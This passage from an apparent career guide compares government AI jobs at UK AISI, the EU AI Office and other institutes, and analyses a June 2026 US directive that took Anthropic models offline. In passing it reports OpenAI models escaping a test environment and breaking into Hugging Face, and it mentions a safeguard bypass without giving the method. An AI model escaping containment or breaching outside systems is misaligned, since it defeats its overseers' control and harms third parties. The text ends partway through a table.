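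### UK AISI as an employer

UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on national security and crime.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that by June 2026 it had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISSI has about an eighth as much money. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Its technical staff come from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, though it does not give the proportions.

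In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over three years, this would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent and probably create many new jobs.

Its research teams cover a wider range of subjects than CAISSI's:

- Cyber misuse: how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks.
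- Safeguards: how well a model's protections against misuse hold up.
- Alignment: whether models reliably behave as their developers intend.
- Control: how to supervise a model that may not be fully trustworthy.
- Autonomy: whether models can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control.
- Human influence: how AI could change people's views or reduce their independence.
- Societal resilience: how society can cope as critical services adopt AI.

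A recent study by the cyber researchers shows the kind of work staff do. They compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to the AI Security Institute.

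This gives officials a rough deadline. If a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking skill today, banks and hospitals may have about half a year to fix their systems before criminals can download a similar model. No company could then withdraw that model or monitor who uses it. The estimate covers only hacking, and the gap may keep shrinking, so it would be unwise to count on the full seven months.

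Staff can also publish much of their work, including a large study in *Science* of how AI persuades people. Researchers who leave UK AISI are therefore more likely than those who leave CAISSI to have papers to show their next employer.

The institute has no power to stop a company releasing a model. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied by describing its research (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). But its leaders have the prime minister's attention. On 29 November 2026 the two directors wrote to Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models, and the next day he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits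 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The move into the prime minister's office could strengthen this access, but the AI Taskforce beside it is mainly meant to promote growth and improve public services. It is too early to tell whether that focus will make inconvenient safety findings harder to raise, though the public letter is a mildly encouraging sign.

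### How UK AISI pays more than the normal scales

Most offers at UK AISI are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to *Research Engineer*, a 2026 job notice. The post was outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists because of the expertise required. UK AISI instead adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. A 2025 notice, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, gave the split between salary and allowance for two senior levels.

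| UK AISI level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| Level 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

These levels are easy to confuse with civil service grades, which are numbered in the opposite direction. A Grade 6 official outranks a Grade 7, but level 7 at UK AISI pays more than level 6.

The allowance makes up more than half of a level 7 researcher's pay and doesn't count towards the pension. The institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £19,900 a year on these figures. The same rate on the full £145,000 would be about £42,000. The pension is still generous, but it is worth less to senior researchers than the headline percentage suggests.

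The allowance has probably helped the institute to compete with universities and other public bodies. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, pays much less for closely related work. In July 2026 it advertised a fixed-term post in its defence and national security programme at £54,612 to £58,482. Another of its posts, in a unit that belongs to the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, paid £45,505 to £51,465.

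But the institute can't match pay at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025, about sixteen times the top of UK AISI's usual pay range. The institute has still hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They must have wanted something besides money, such as early access to several companies' models. It is hard to tell how many would have come without the allowance.

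Higher pay has not kept the leadership stable either. Ilott left in 2025 to become the government's director general for AI, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell were in charge. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Most of these people stayed in or close to government, so the turnover has reduced the institute's continuity more than the state's expertise. There seems to be no public figure for researcher turnover at the institute.

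Recruitment is much harder elsewhere in government. Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half the posts in civil service digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024. In a National Audit Office survey, 70 per cent of public bodies said a lack of skills was a barrier to using AI. A department that wants one machine learning engineer to check a benefits system usually can't match the pay, computing power or colleagues at UK AISI. An engineer there may have more effect on daily services than an additional researcher at the institute would, but will have fewer people to learn from.

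### Intelligence and defence

GCHQ intercepts communications and protects British networks. Its chief AI officer studied threats from AI and pushed for faster, responsible use of it by the intelligence agencies, according to Beaumont's official biography, *Interim Director*. Most of GCHQ's work is secret, but its National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice and helps organisations recover from serious attacks. The centre may suit someone who wants to work on national security and still talk to outside researchers.

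The Ministry of Defence employs civilians to buy and test military AI, advise on the law and write policy on autonomous weapons. In July 2025 it launched UK Defence Innovation, with a protected budget of £400 million a year, to get new technology to the armed forces faster.

The October announcement should create jobs in related fields. It included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences. Another £100 million will go to an AI Biosecurity Lab for detecting biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits could be worth twice the government's own investment, so the lab could become quite dependent on companies whose products other officials test.

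### Ways in

The Fast Stream, the main graduate scheme, moves recruits through several posts and prepares them for jobs at around Grade 7. It is a good way to learn how government works, but recruits have limited control over their postings, so someone determined to work on AI may do better to apply for a specific job.

Most jobs are open to outsiders and appear on the Civil Service Jobs website. UK AISI also advertises on its own careers page. Under the Civil Service Commission's rules, a job advert must list the selection criteria, and panels score candidates against them. Applicants should therefore give evidence for each criterion, even if it seems obvious from their CV.

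People can also join on secondment from a company or university. UK AISI warns that secondees may get different benefits from direct employees. Before accepting, a secondee may want to ask who will pay for the pension and whether the old job will still be there at the end. A few senior people join as expert advisers, usually because ministers or officials already know their work. ARIA also hires programme directors for fixed terms.

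### Nationality and vetting

British citizens can apply for any civil service post. Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain and many EU citizens with settled status can apply for most of them. Departments reserve some sensitive posts for British citizens, and GCHQ requires British citizenship.

UK AISI has been more flexible and has encouraged people who don't meet the standard nationality rules to apply. Its chemistry and biology team is an exception. A 2025 notice for that team, *Research Scientist*, required applicants to be able to pass Developed Vetting, which it described as largely restricted to UK nationals. An Indian or Canadian researcher living in London might therefore be able to join the alignment team but not the team that studies biological weapons.

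| Check | What it is for | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | All civil servants | Identity, right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work near public figures or at sensitive sites | The baseline plus security service records |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to Secret material | The above plus finances and fuller criminal records |
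| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to Top Secret material | The above plus a long interview, referees and a closer look at finances |

As in the United States, an employer has to sponsor the applicant for security clearance. UK AISI's 2025 notice required Security Check (SC) clearance, at least two years' residence in Britain and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting (DV). The residence rule also affects British citizens. A citizen who has spent the past five years at a laboratory in San Francisco may have too little recent history in Britain for officials to check.

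The baseline check is usually quick, while DV commonly takes months. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the vetting service had been missing its targets for DV. In July 2026 the government announced that security vetting would move to a new OneGov Delivery Agency, together with the service that runs much of the government's recruitment. This might eventually speed up hiring, but reorganisations often cause delays at first. Applicants for posts that need DV can ask whether they could start on SC and do unclassified work in the meantime.

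## Government AI careers in the European Union and other countries

Since 2 August 2026, officials at the European AI Office have been able to order AI companies to hand over documents about their models, whereas CAISI and UK AISI depend on companies' cooperation. The office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

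### What the AI Office can do

The office's powers are meant to escalate, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand technical documentation and summaries of a model's training data. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can tell the company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the EU market. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

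The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding documents or refusing access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3 per cent limit to those violations too. Staff investigate and prepare the case, and the Commission imposes the fine.

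The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models might cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, had to answer extra questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners were then urging the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if needed, fines, so its public record so far seems to be mostly questions.

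In one of those incidents, in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear what the office could do about the escape, according to a New York Times report that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

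The office also shares responsibility for enforcing the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. Fines for breaking the bans can reach 7 per cent of turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Since 2 December the bans have covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until December 2027.

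### Staff numbers and shortages

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff by mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the people who evaluate models. Many of the staff outside that unit promote AI research and its use in industry. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, two of the office's six, do most of the enforcement, and Politis puts their combined staff at 71.

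The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these two units in 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110 people if nobody leaves. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, wanted more than 200 by the end of 2025, according to European Business Review. Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for full enforcement, recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Both want a tougher regulator, but the units' 71 people are still a small staff for checking the claims of companies with thousands of engineers.

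The office has struggled to fill even its existing posts. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The later figure of 140 suggests it fell well short. Transformer blames low pay, slow hiring and the small number of AI experts who are EU citizens and willing to live in Brussels. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, and at least two staff members left for UK AISI. Applications for the lead scientific adviser post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now holds it.

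### Four kinds of contract

Two people doing similar work at the AI Office can have very different pay and job security, depending on their contracts. The pay figures below come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025) and exclude allowances.

| Contract | Selection | Longest stay | Basic monthly pay | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
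| Permanent official | EU-wide competition, then an interview for a post | Until retirement | €6,153 at entry grade AD5, €8,911 at AD8 | A year or more |
| Temporary agent | Application for a specific post | Usually six years at the Commission | Same scale as officials | Varies with the post |
| Contract agent | Database of candidates, tests and interview | Six years for the AI Office's 2027 posts | €4,449 to €9,335 for graduate-level work | Several months |
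| Seconded national expert | Application through a national administration | Usually four years | Home salary, plus an EU allowance | Depends on the home employer |

The pay rates date from July 2025. Union Syndicale's *US Flash July 2026* (2026), a staff union newsletter, forecasts a rise of more than 3 per cent, backdated to July 2026. EU staff pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, so comparisons with gross pay elsewhere can be misleading.

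Officials, temporary agents and contract agents normally have to be citizens of an EU country, so an American or British researcher without EU citizenship usually can't apply. Applicants for these posts also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a working knowledge of a second. Seconded experts must already work for a public administration, usually in an EU country, which rules out people working at start-ups.

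Permanent posts are the most secure and the hardest to get. The latest general competition for graduates drew 174,727 applicants (EU Careers, 2026) for 1,490 places on a reserve list. Applications closed in March 2026, but the tests will continue into 2027. A place on the list doesn't guarantee a job. It lets EU institutions hire the person within one year, or three for specialists, according to Euronews' *EPSO exam record breaking participation with only 3 success rate* (2026).

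AI specialists have a better option in a separate competition at grade AD8, which has its own artificial intelligence field. Applications closed on 13 October 2026, and candidates have until 14 January 2027 to upload supporting documents, according to EU Careers' *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* (2026). The starting salary is twice that of a contract agent at the bottom of the graduate scale. Someone who joins the AI Office on a contract would benefit from entering such competitions early, because the contract never becomes permanent.

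### A technology specialist's application

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises jobs for contract agents to evaluate AI models and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. The skills it lists range from finding ways past a model's safeguards to forecasting AI progress.

The engineer must complete a form by noon on 8 September 2026 and also register in the EU's database of contract staff. Neither step is an application for a particular job. When a vacancy arises, managers search the forms for the best matches and may invite the engineer to computer-based multiple-choice tests and an interview. The Commission doesn't have to make an offer even if the engineer passes both, and the posts depend on the 2027 budget.

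If all goes well, the engineer could start at any time in 2027, about four to fifteen months after the deadline. Basic pay at grade 14, one above the bottom of the graduate scale, is €5,034 a month. An expatriation allowance of 16 per cent brings this to about €70,000 a year before EU tax and pension contributions. Senior researchers at UK AISI earn roughly twice as much.

The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to up to six. Engineers have to move to Brussels with only a year's guaranteed work, which is a lot to ask of somebody with a family or a permanent job. The Commission might fill these posts more easily if it offered longer first contracts.

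### The scientific panel and the national authorities

The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Members are outside advisers, not officials, but they can formally alert the office to a systemic risk. An alert can lead to an evaluation, which the office can appoint panel members to carry out. The panel may suit a professor who wants some influence on enforcement without leaving a university.

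National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems that do not come from the company that built the underlying model. They would usually be responsible for a hospital's diagnostic software, for example. Many governments were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point, according to Gao.

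Ireland planned to open an independent AI Office of Ireland by August 2026 (Foxxe Labs, *Ireland Advances AI Office Creation as EU Ramps Up Implementation*, 2026). Spain already had a specialised agency in A Coruña. There seem to be no comparable public staffing figures for the national authorities, so applicants may have to ask how many staff work on AI and how many of those are engineers.

AI jobs in national governments fall under each country's civil service rules and usually require its language. EU citizens can generally work in any member state, but governments may hire only their own nationals for posts that exercise public authority, which may well include inspectors who can order products off the market. National officials can also influence policy in Brussels through the AI Board, where member states compare how they apply the AI Act.

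### AI institutes in six other countries

Several other governments set up AI safety institutes between 2024 and 2026, often inside a university or research body. The table describes the original arrangements, which may have changed.

| Country | Host of the institute | Who employs the staff | Openness to foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The federal innovation department | The civil service, with outside researchers on grants | Citizens and permanent residents get preference |
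| Japan | A public technology agency | The agency, with secondees from elsewhere | Possible in principle, but Japanese is usually necessary |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | The university | Possible with a work pass |
| South Korea | A state-funded electronics research institute | The research institute | Possible in principle, but Korean is usually necessary |
| India | A network of universities and research bodies, which the IT ministry coordinates | Mostly the member institutions | Depends on the institution |
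| Australia | The federal industry department | The civil service | Citizenship normally required, with exceptions |

The budgets that governments have announced are small. In 2024, Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is far less than UK AISI gets. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute in 2025. The Canadian institute is abbreviated CAISI, as the American centre formerly was, so job seekers can easily confuse the two.

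In Singapore and South Korea, a researcher can work on government AI testing without becoming a civil servant. This makes it easier to hire foreigners and publish papers, but puts staff further from officials with legal powers. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026, which the science ministry enforces. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), much less than a large company could be fined in the European Union. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines.

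### China

Chinese officials can delay a chatbot's release, a power that American and European officials mostly lack. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online censorship, runs this system. Much of what its officials check is political content rather than the dangers that CAISI tests for.

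The usual way into a Chinese ministry is the national civil service examination, which is open only to Chinese citizens. Technical specialists can also influence policy from state research bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The academy's staff study AI companies, test products and help draft policy.

Standards committees offer another route into AI policy. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, brings together officials, academics and company engineers to turn broad rules into specific tests. For example, if a law requires training data to be safe, a standard might set how many samples a company must check and what share may fail. An engineer who drafts such a requirement can affect every company that has to register a chatbot.

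In February 2025, several Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network, so people who want to do its work generally need a job at one of its members. Foreign researchers may find university posts in China, but working closely with a state body there could make it very hard to get an American security clearance later.

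### Do only American posts matter?

80,000 Hours argues that the US government is important, and some people go further and conclude that only American posts are worth having. The best reason to think so is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest public models, are all American. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic affected customers everywhere, while the AI Office can remove a model only from the EU market.

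The EU market has about 450 million people, so few companies would abandon it lightly. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI there. A developer that improves its safety tests to comply will probably not run worse tests for American customers, since it often sells the same model in both markets. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told Transformer that leading developers had shown interest in using the EU's code of practice as a worldwide baseline.

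How much this matters depends on which uses of AI are most dangerous. European officials have considerable leverage over models that companies want to sell, but much less over models that companies use privately to speed up their own research, which may become the more serious risk. Companies can also delay European launches or leave out certain features. Legal powers also achieve little if political leaders hesitate to use them, and the New York Times reported in September that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily.

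Smaller states mostly have to work through other states and international bodies. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing shared ways to test advanced models. Few people have the expertise for this work, so a good engineer from a small institute can shape a testing method. Finland and Norway have led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed the proposal, and the EU backs it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. But the Trump administration opposes international regulation, and without American cooperation a monitoring body would struggle to learn what the most important AI companies are doing.

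So the claim is too strong, although the American government has the most power over the leading companies. A European investigator can now demand documents that an engineer at CAISSI can only request, which is a good reason to prefer some posts in Brussels to some in Washington. Many people also can't choose between the two. CAISSI hires only US citizens, so the engineer from Lisbon can't work there but can apply to the AI Office.

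## What influence an official has over AI policy

An official's influence can mean the legal authority of the post, discretion in carrying out decisions, control over the information and drafts that senior people read, or the difference made by having one person in the post rather than another. A European investigator's power to demand documents is easy to look up because the AI Act sets it out, but much of what people call influence in government is harder to see.

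### Four meanings of influence

Suppose an American company applies for a licence to sell 2,000 AI chips to a foreign university, and a senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security signs the refusal. The official has formal authority, since the law lets whoever holds that post refuse. But if the White House has already promised to block the sale and a lawyer has written the letter, anyone else in the post would have signed it too.

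When no senior official cares about a chip licensing case, the licensing officer has discretion. The officer has to judge whether there is an "unacceptable" risk that the chips will reach an army, and the rules don't say how much evidence that takes. But the officer can't sign the refusal, works from a file that other people put together, and may well reach the same answer as a colleague would.

The analyst who compiles the file controls the information in it but does not make the decision. If the university shares a laboratory with a missile manufacturer, the analyst can mention this in the first paragraph or in a footnote. The placement won't matter if the defence department is going to raise the fact anyway.

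Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens with a given person in a post and what would happen with the likely alternative. Suppose a bureau is considering a licence for 2,000 chips to go to a university. An engineer from another team, who has no authority or discretion over the case and no access to the file, hears about it at lunch and remarks that the university's cooling system could never support that many chips, so most of them must be going somewhere else. The bureau refuses the licence because of a problem that nobody else in the building would have noticed.

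For someone who takes a government job to improve AI policy, counterfactual influence is what matters, and the other three are useful mainly for gaining it.

### Who could have changed the June directive

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, is a good case study because reporters and officials have described most of the steps involved.

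*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the letter to a phone call the day before. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The letter arrived just after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

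Some officials had wanted controls before Jassy called. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that Anthropic had angered the administration by giving access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organisations than officials had expected. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and its account makes Amazon's part look smaller, though it may still be accurate.

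Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. The call very likely played some part, since the letter followed it by about a day. The two accounts could both be true if the call prompted the tests.

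President Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had the formal authority. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted at Trump's direction. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called back to point out that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Bessent had no authority over exports and did not oversee AI testing, but he heard the warning before the officials responsible for those areas. He could probably have passed it to the testers and suggested waiting a week for their answer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a dispute between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. If Jassy had called Cairncross instead, the response might have been slower, since Bessent's allies were accusing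 Cairncross of lacking urgency.

Most of the career officials who normally review exports had no chance to object. The departments of state, defence and energy review ordinary licence applications, but this was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler told the committee that such letters don't require those departments' approval. An energy department expert who had spent ten years working towards a place in that review would have had no say in the year's most important export decision on AI models.

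Commerce's lawyers were better placed to influence the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export.

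A lawyer who raised these points might have got a narrower letter. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, though only for Mythos 5. But Lutnick wanted the models offline, so a drafter could probably have reduced the letter's side effects but not kept the models online.

Technical staff had much more influence over how the ban ended. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes to Fable's safeguards, but CAISI and the NSA judged them inadequate, an official told Axios. The company then made further changes. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), these included a new filter that, more than 99 per cent of the time, blocks the technique Amazon had found. Agency heads approved the changes one after another, and Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export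 restrictions* quotes him citing the bureau's evaluation of the remaining risks.

The testers couldn't lift the ban themselves, but a tester who had accepted the first changes might have shortened it by several days. A tester who insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass might have made the ban permanent, because many security experts think no company can build such safeguards.

Jassy, who held no government post, may have made the choice that mattered most. But given the NSA's earlier pressure, it is quite possible that another incident would have led to controls within weeks.

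### The argument for taking such a job

80,000 Hours makes the best-known case for working on AI policy in government. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Government decisions will shape how AI develops.
2. Particular posts shape those decisions.
3. One more capable person in such a post changes the outcome.
4. That person will judge rightly.
5. The person's alternative job would do less good.

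The main objection to the claim about government decisions is that companies build the technology and move faster than the law. 80,000 Hours itself gives the example of the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws against it in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising until 2022 because of illegal fentanyl. 80,000 Hours replies that rules on AI could fail in the same way, so the government needs capable people to write and update them.

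The June directive also supports the premise, which is probably the least doubtful of the five. Officials took two models offline in an evening, and the effects outlasted the ban. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, computing power and help from its own staff. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released its next model to a small group of partners first because the government asked it to.

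It is much harder to know in advance which posts will matter. Few people planning a career in AI policy in 2020 would have chosen the Treasury. 80,000 Hours titled a newsletter article *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, though the text claims only that some roles are much more promising than others. The title seems about right to me for June, when most federal staff who work on AI had no part in the decision.

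The reply is that an informed guess is still better than chance. 80,000 Hours lists the Commerce Department among the most relevant departments because it contains NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, both of which were involved in June. It also advises against taking a junior civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion is usually slow. In giving that advice, 80,000 Hours accepts much of the objection, since junior jobs are the ones most newcomers can get.

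Enthusiasts are most likely to overlook the premise about good judgement, which matters because a capable person with a mistaken view can do more damage than an incapable one. An official who feared dangerous models might well have pushed for the June controls. But Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the ban removed a useful product and left the dangerous ability available elsewhere.

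80,000 Hours warns that newcomers could do harm by tying AI safety to one political camp, giving false reassurance that someone is managing the risks, or holding back very useful technology. A bad policy is also harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report. 80,000 Hours recommends ruling out options with a large downside and learning from experienced people first. This should prevent some careless mistakes, but it does little to resolve sincere disagreement over how much risk is acceptable.

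A researcher might do more good by improving safeguards at an AI company than by working in government. Outsiders are also freer to speak. The experts who signed the open letter could contradict the administration in public, which a serving official could hardly do. 80,000 Hours replies that ideas achieve nothing until someone in government adopts them, and quotes Andrew Selee, a former think-tank executive, who thought most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by the policies they got adopted.

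The point about think tanks is fair, but the comparison with technical work also depends on who would fill the job the person leaves. A company with hundreds of good applicants for a research post loses little when one researcher goes to Washington, but a specialist with rare skills may be hard to replace.

### Evidence that individual officials matter

Replacement is also the main objection to the claim that one more capable person changes the outcome. If an agency would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the person who takes the job adds only what they do better than that other hire would have. Economists have measured how much officials' performance differs in work where the results are easy to count.

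In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. They focused on standard goods, for which a procurement officer's job is mainly to get a low price, and used the wording of contracts to group purchases of the same item. Many hospitals, schools and ministries worked with several officers, and many officers worked for several bodies, so the economists could see how prices changed when the same hospital switched officers.

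In Russia, procurement officers and the bodies they bought for together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in quality-adjusted prices. Individual officers accounted for about half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would have saved about 12 per cent of its procurement spending, or $10 billion a year.

Best and colleagues also found that the same policy's effect depended on which buyers applied it. Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders only 85 per cent of their bid if their goods were foreign. This lowered prices by 12 per cent for the least effective quarter of buyers, but by only 0.7 per cent for the most effective quarter. The less effective buyers had been attracting few bidders, and the preference brought in more local ones. This supports 80,000 Hours' view that carrying out a policy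 can matter as much as designing it.

Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied managers who moved between offices of Italy's social security agency. A manager one standard deviation above the average, which means better than roughly five-sixths of colleagues, raised an office's productivity by 10 per cent. Productivity was the number of claims an office processed per worker, with more weight on complicated claims, according to an earlier draft by Fenizia. Differences between managers explained 9 per cent of the variation in productivity, and the faster offices did not do worse work.

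The Italian managers could rarely dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze limited recruitment. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a good manager arrived, apparently because the manager gave the more prestigious tasks to productive junior staff. The managers' discretion over who did what was enough to change the results.

Neither study compares a successful applicant with the runner-up. Suppose ten people apply for a manager's job, their ability follows a bell curve, and the panel ranks them perfectly. On average, the best would be about half a standard deviation better than the second best, which would be worth about 5 per cent on Fenizia's estimate. Real panels make mistakes, so the average advantage would be smaller. An applicant with no serious rival could add much more, which is a reason to look for posts that agencies have struggled to fill.

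Results are less consistent in organisations with several goals. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Propper, Janke and Sadun, 2019) found, according to Fenizia's summary, that chief executives in the English health service could not systematically improve an index combining many aspects of hospital performance. But *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) found that a Chilean reform of how public hospitals chose and paid their chiefs cut deaths in hospital by about 8 per cent, and that the improvement came from hospitals whose new chiefs had management training.

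AI policy work is even less like buying paper or processing pension claims. A Russian procurement officer makes many similar purchases, everyone agrees that a lower price is better, and the result is known at once. An adviser might face one decision like the June directive in a career, share it with a dozen other people, and never learn whether it was right. The studies are therefore most useful for judging jobs such as buying AI systems, processing export licences or managing a team of testers. They are little help in estimating how much an adviser changes policy. That effect could be larger than the effects the studies measured, because a single decision can affect a whole industry, or close to zero, because many other people can overrule the adviser.

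### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to compare posts is to multiply the chance of being in the post when an important decision comes up by the chance of changing that decision and by how much is at stake. The chance of changing the decision should count only changes the likely replacement would not have made.

Suppose one decision on AI matters far more than the rest, and the better choice is worth 1,000 points more than the worse one. A fast entrant joins through a fellowship, stays three years and has a 40 per cent chance of working in an office that takes part in the decision. A slow entrant needs seven years to become senior, but then has a 50 per cent chance of holding a relevant post and four times the fast entrant's chance of changing the decision.

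In one scenario, the decision will probably come soon, with an 80 per cent chance that it falls in the first three years and a 10 per cent chance that it falls after the seventh. In the other, it will probably come later, with a 30 per cent chance that it falls in the first three years and a 50 per cent chance that it falls after the seventh. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Chance of being in post | Chance of changing the decision | Points at stake | Expected gain |
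|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast entrant, decision likely soon | 80% × 40% = 32% | 1% | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Slow entrant, decision likely soon | 10% × 50% = 5% | 4% | 1,000 | 2.0 |
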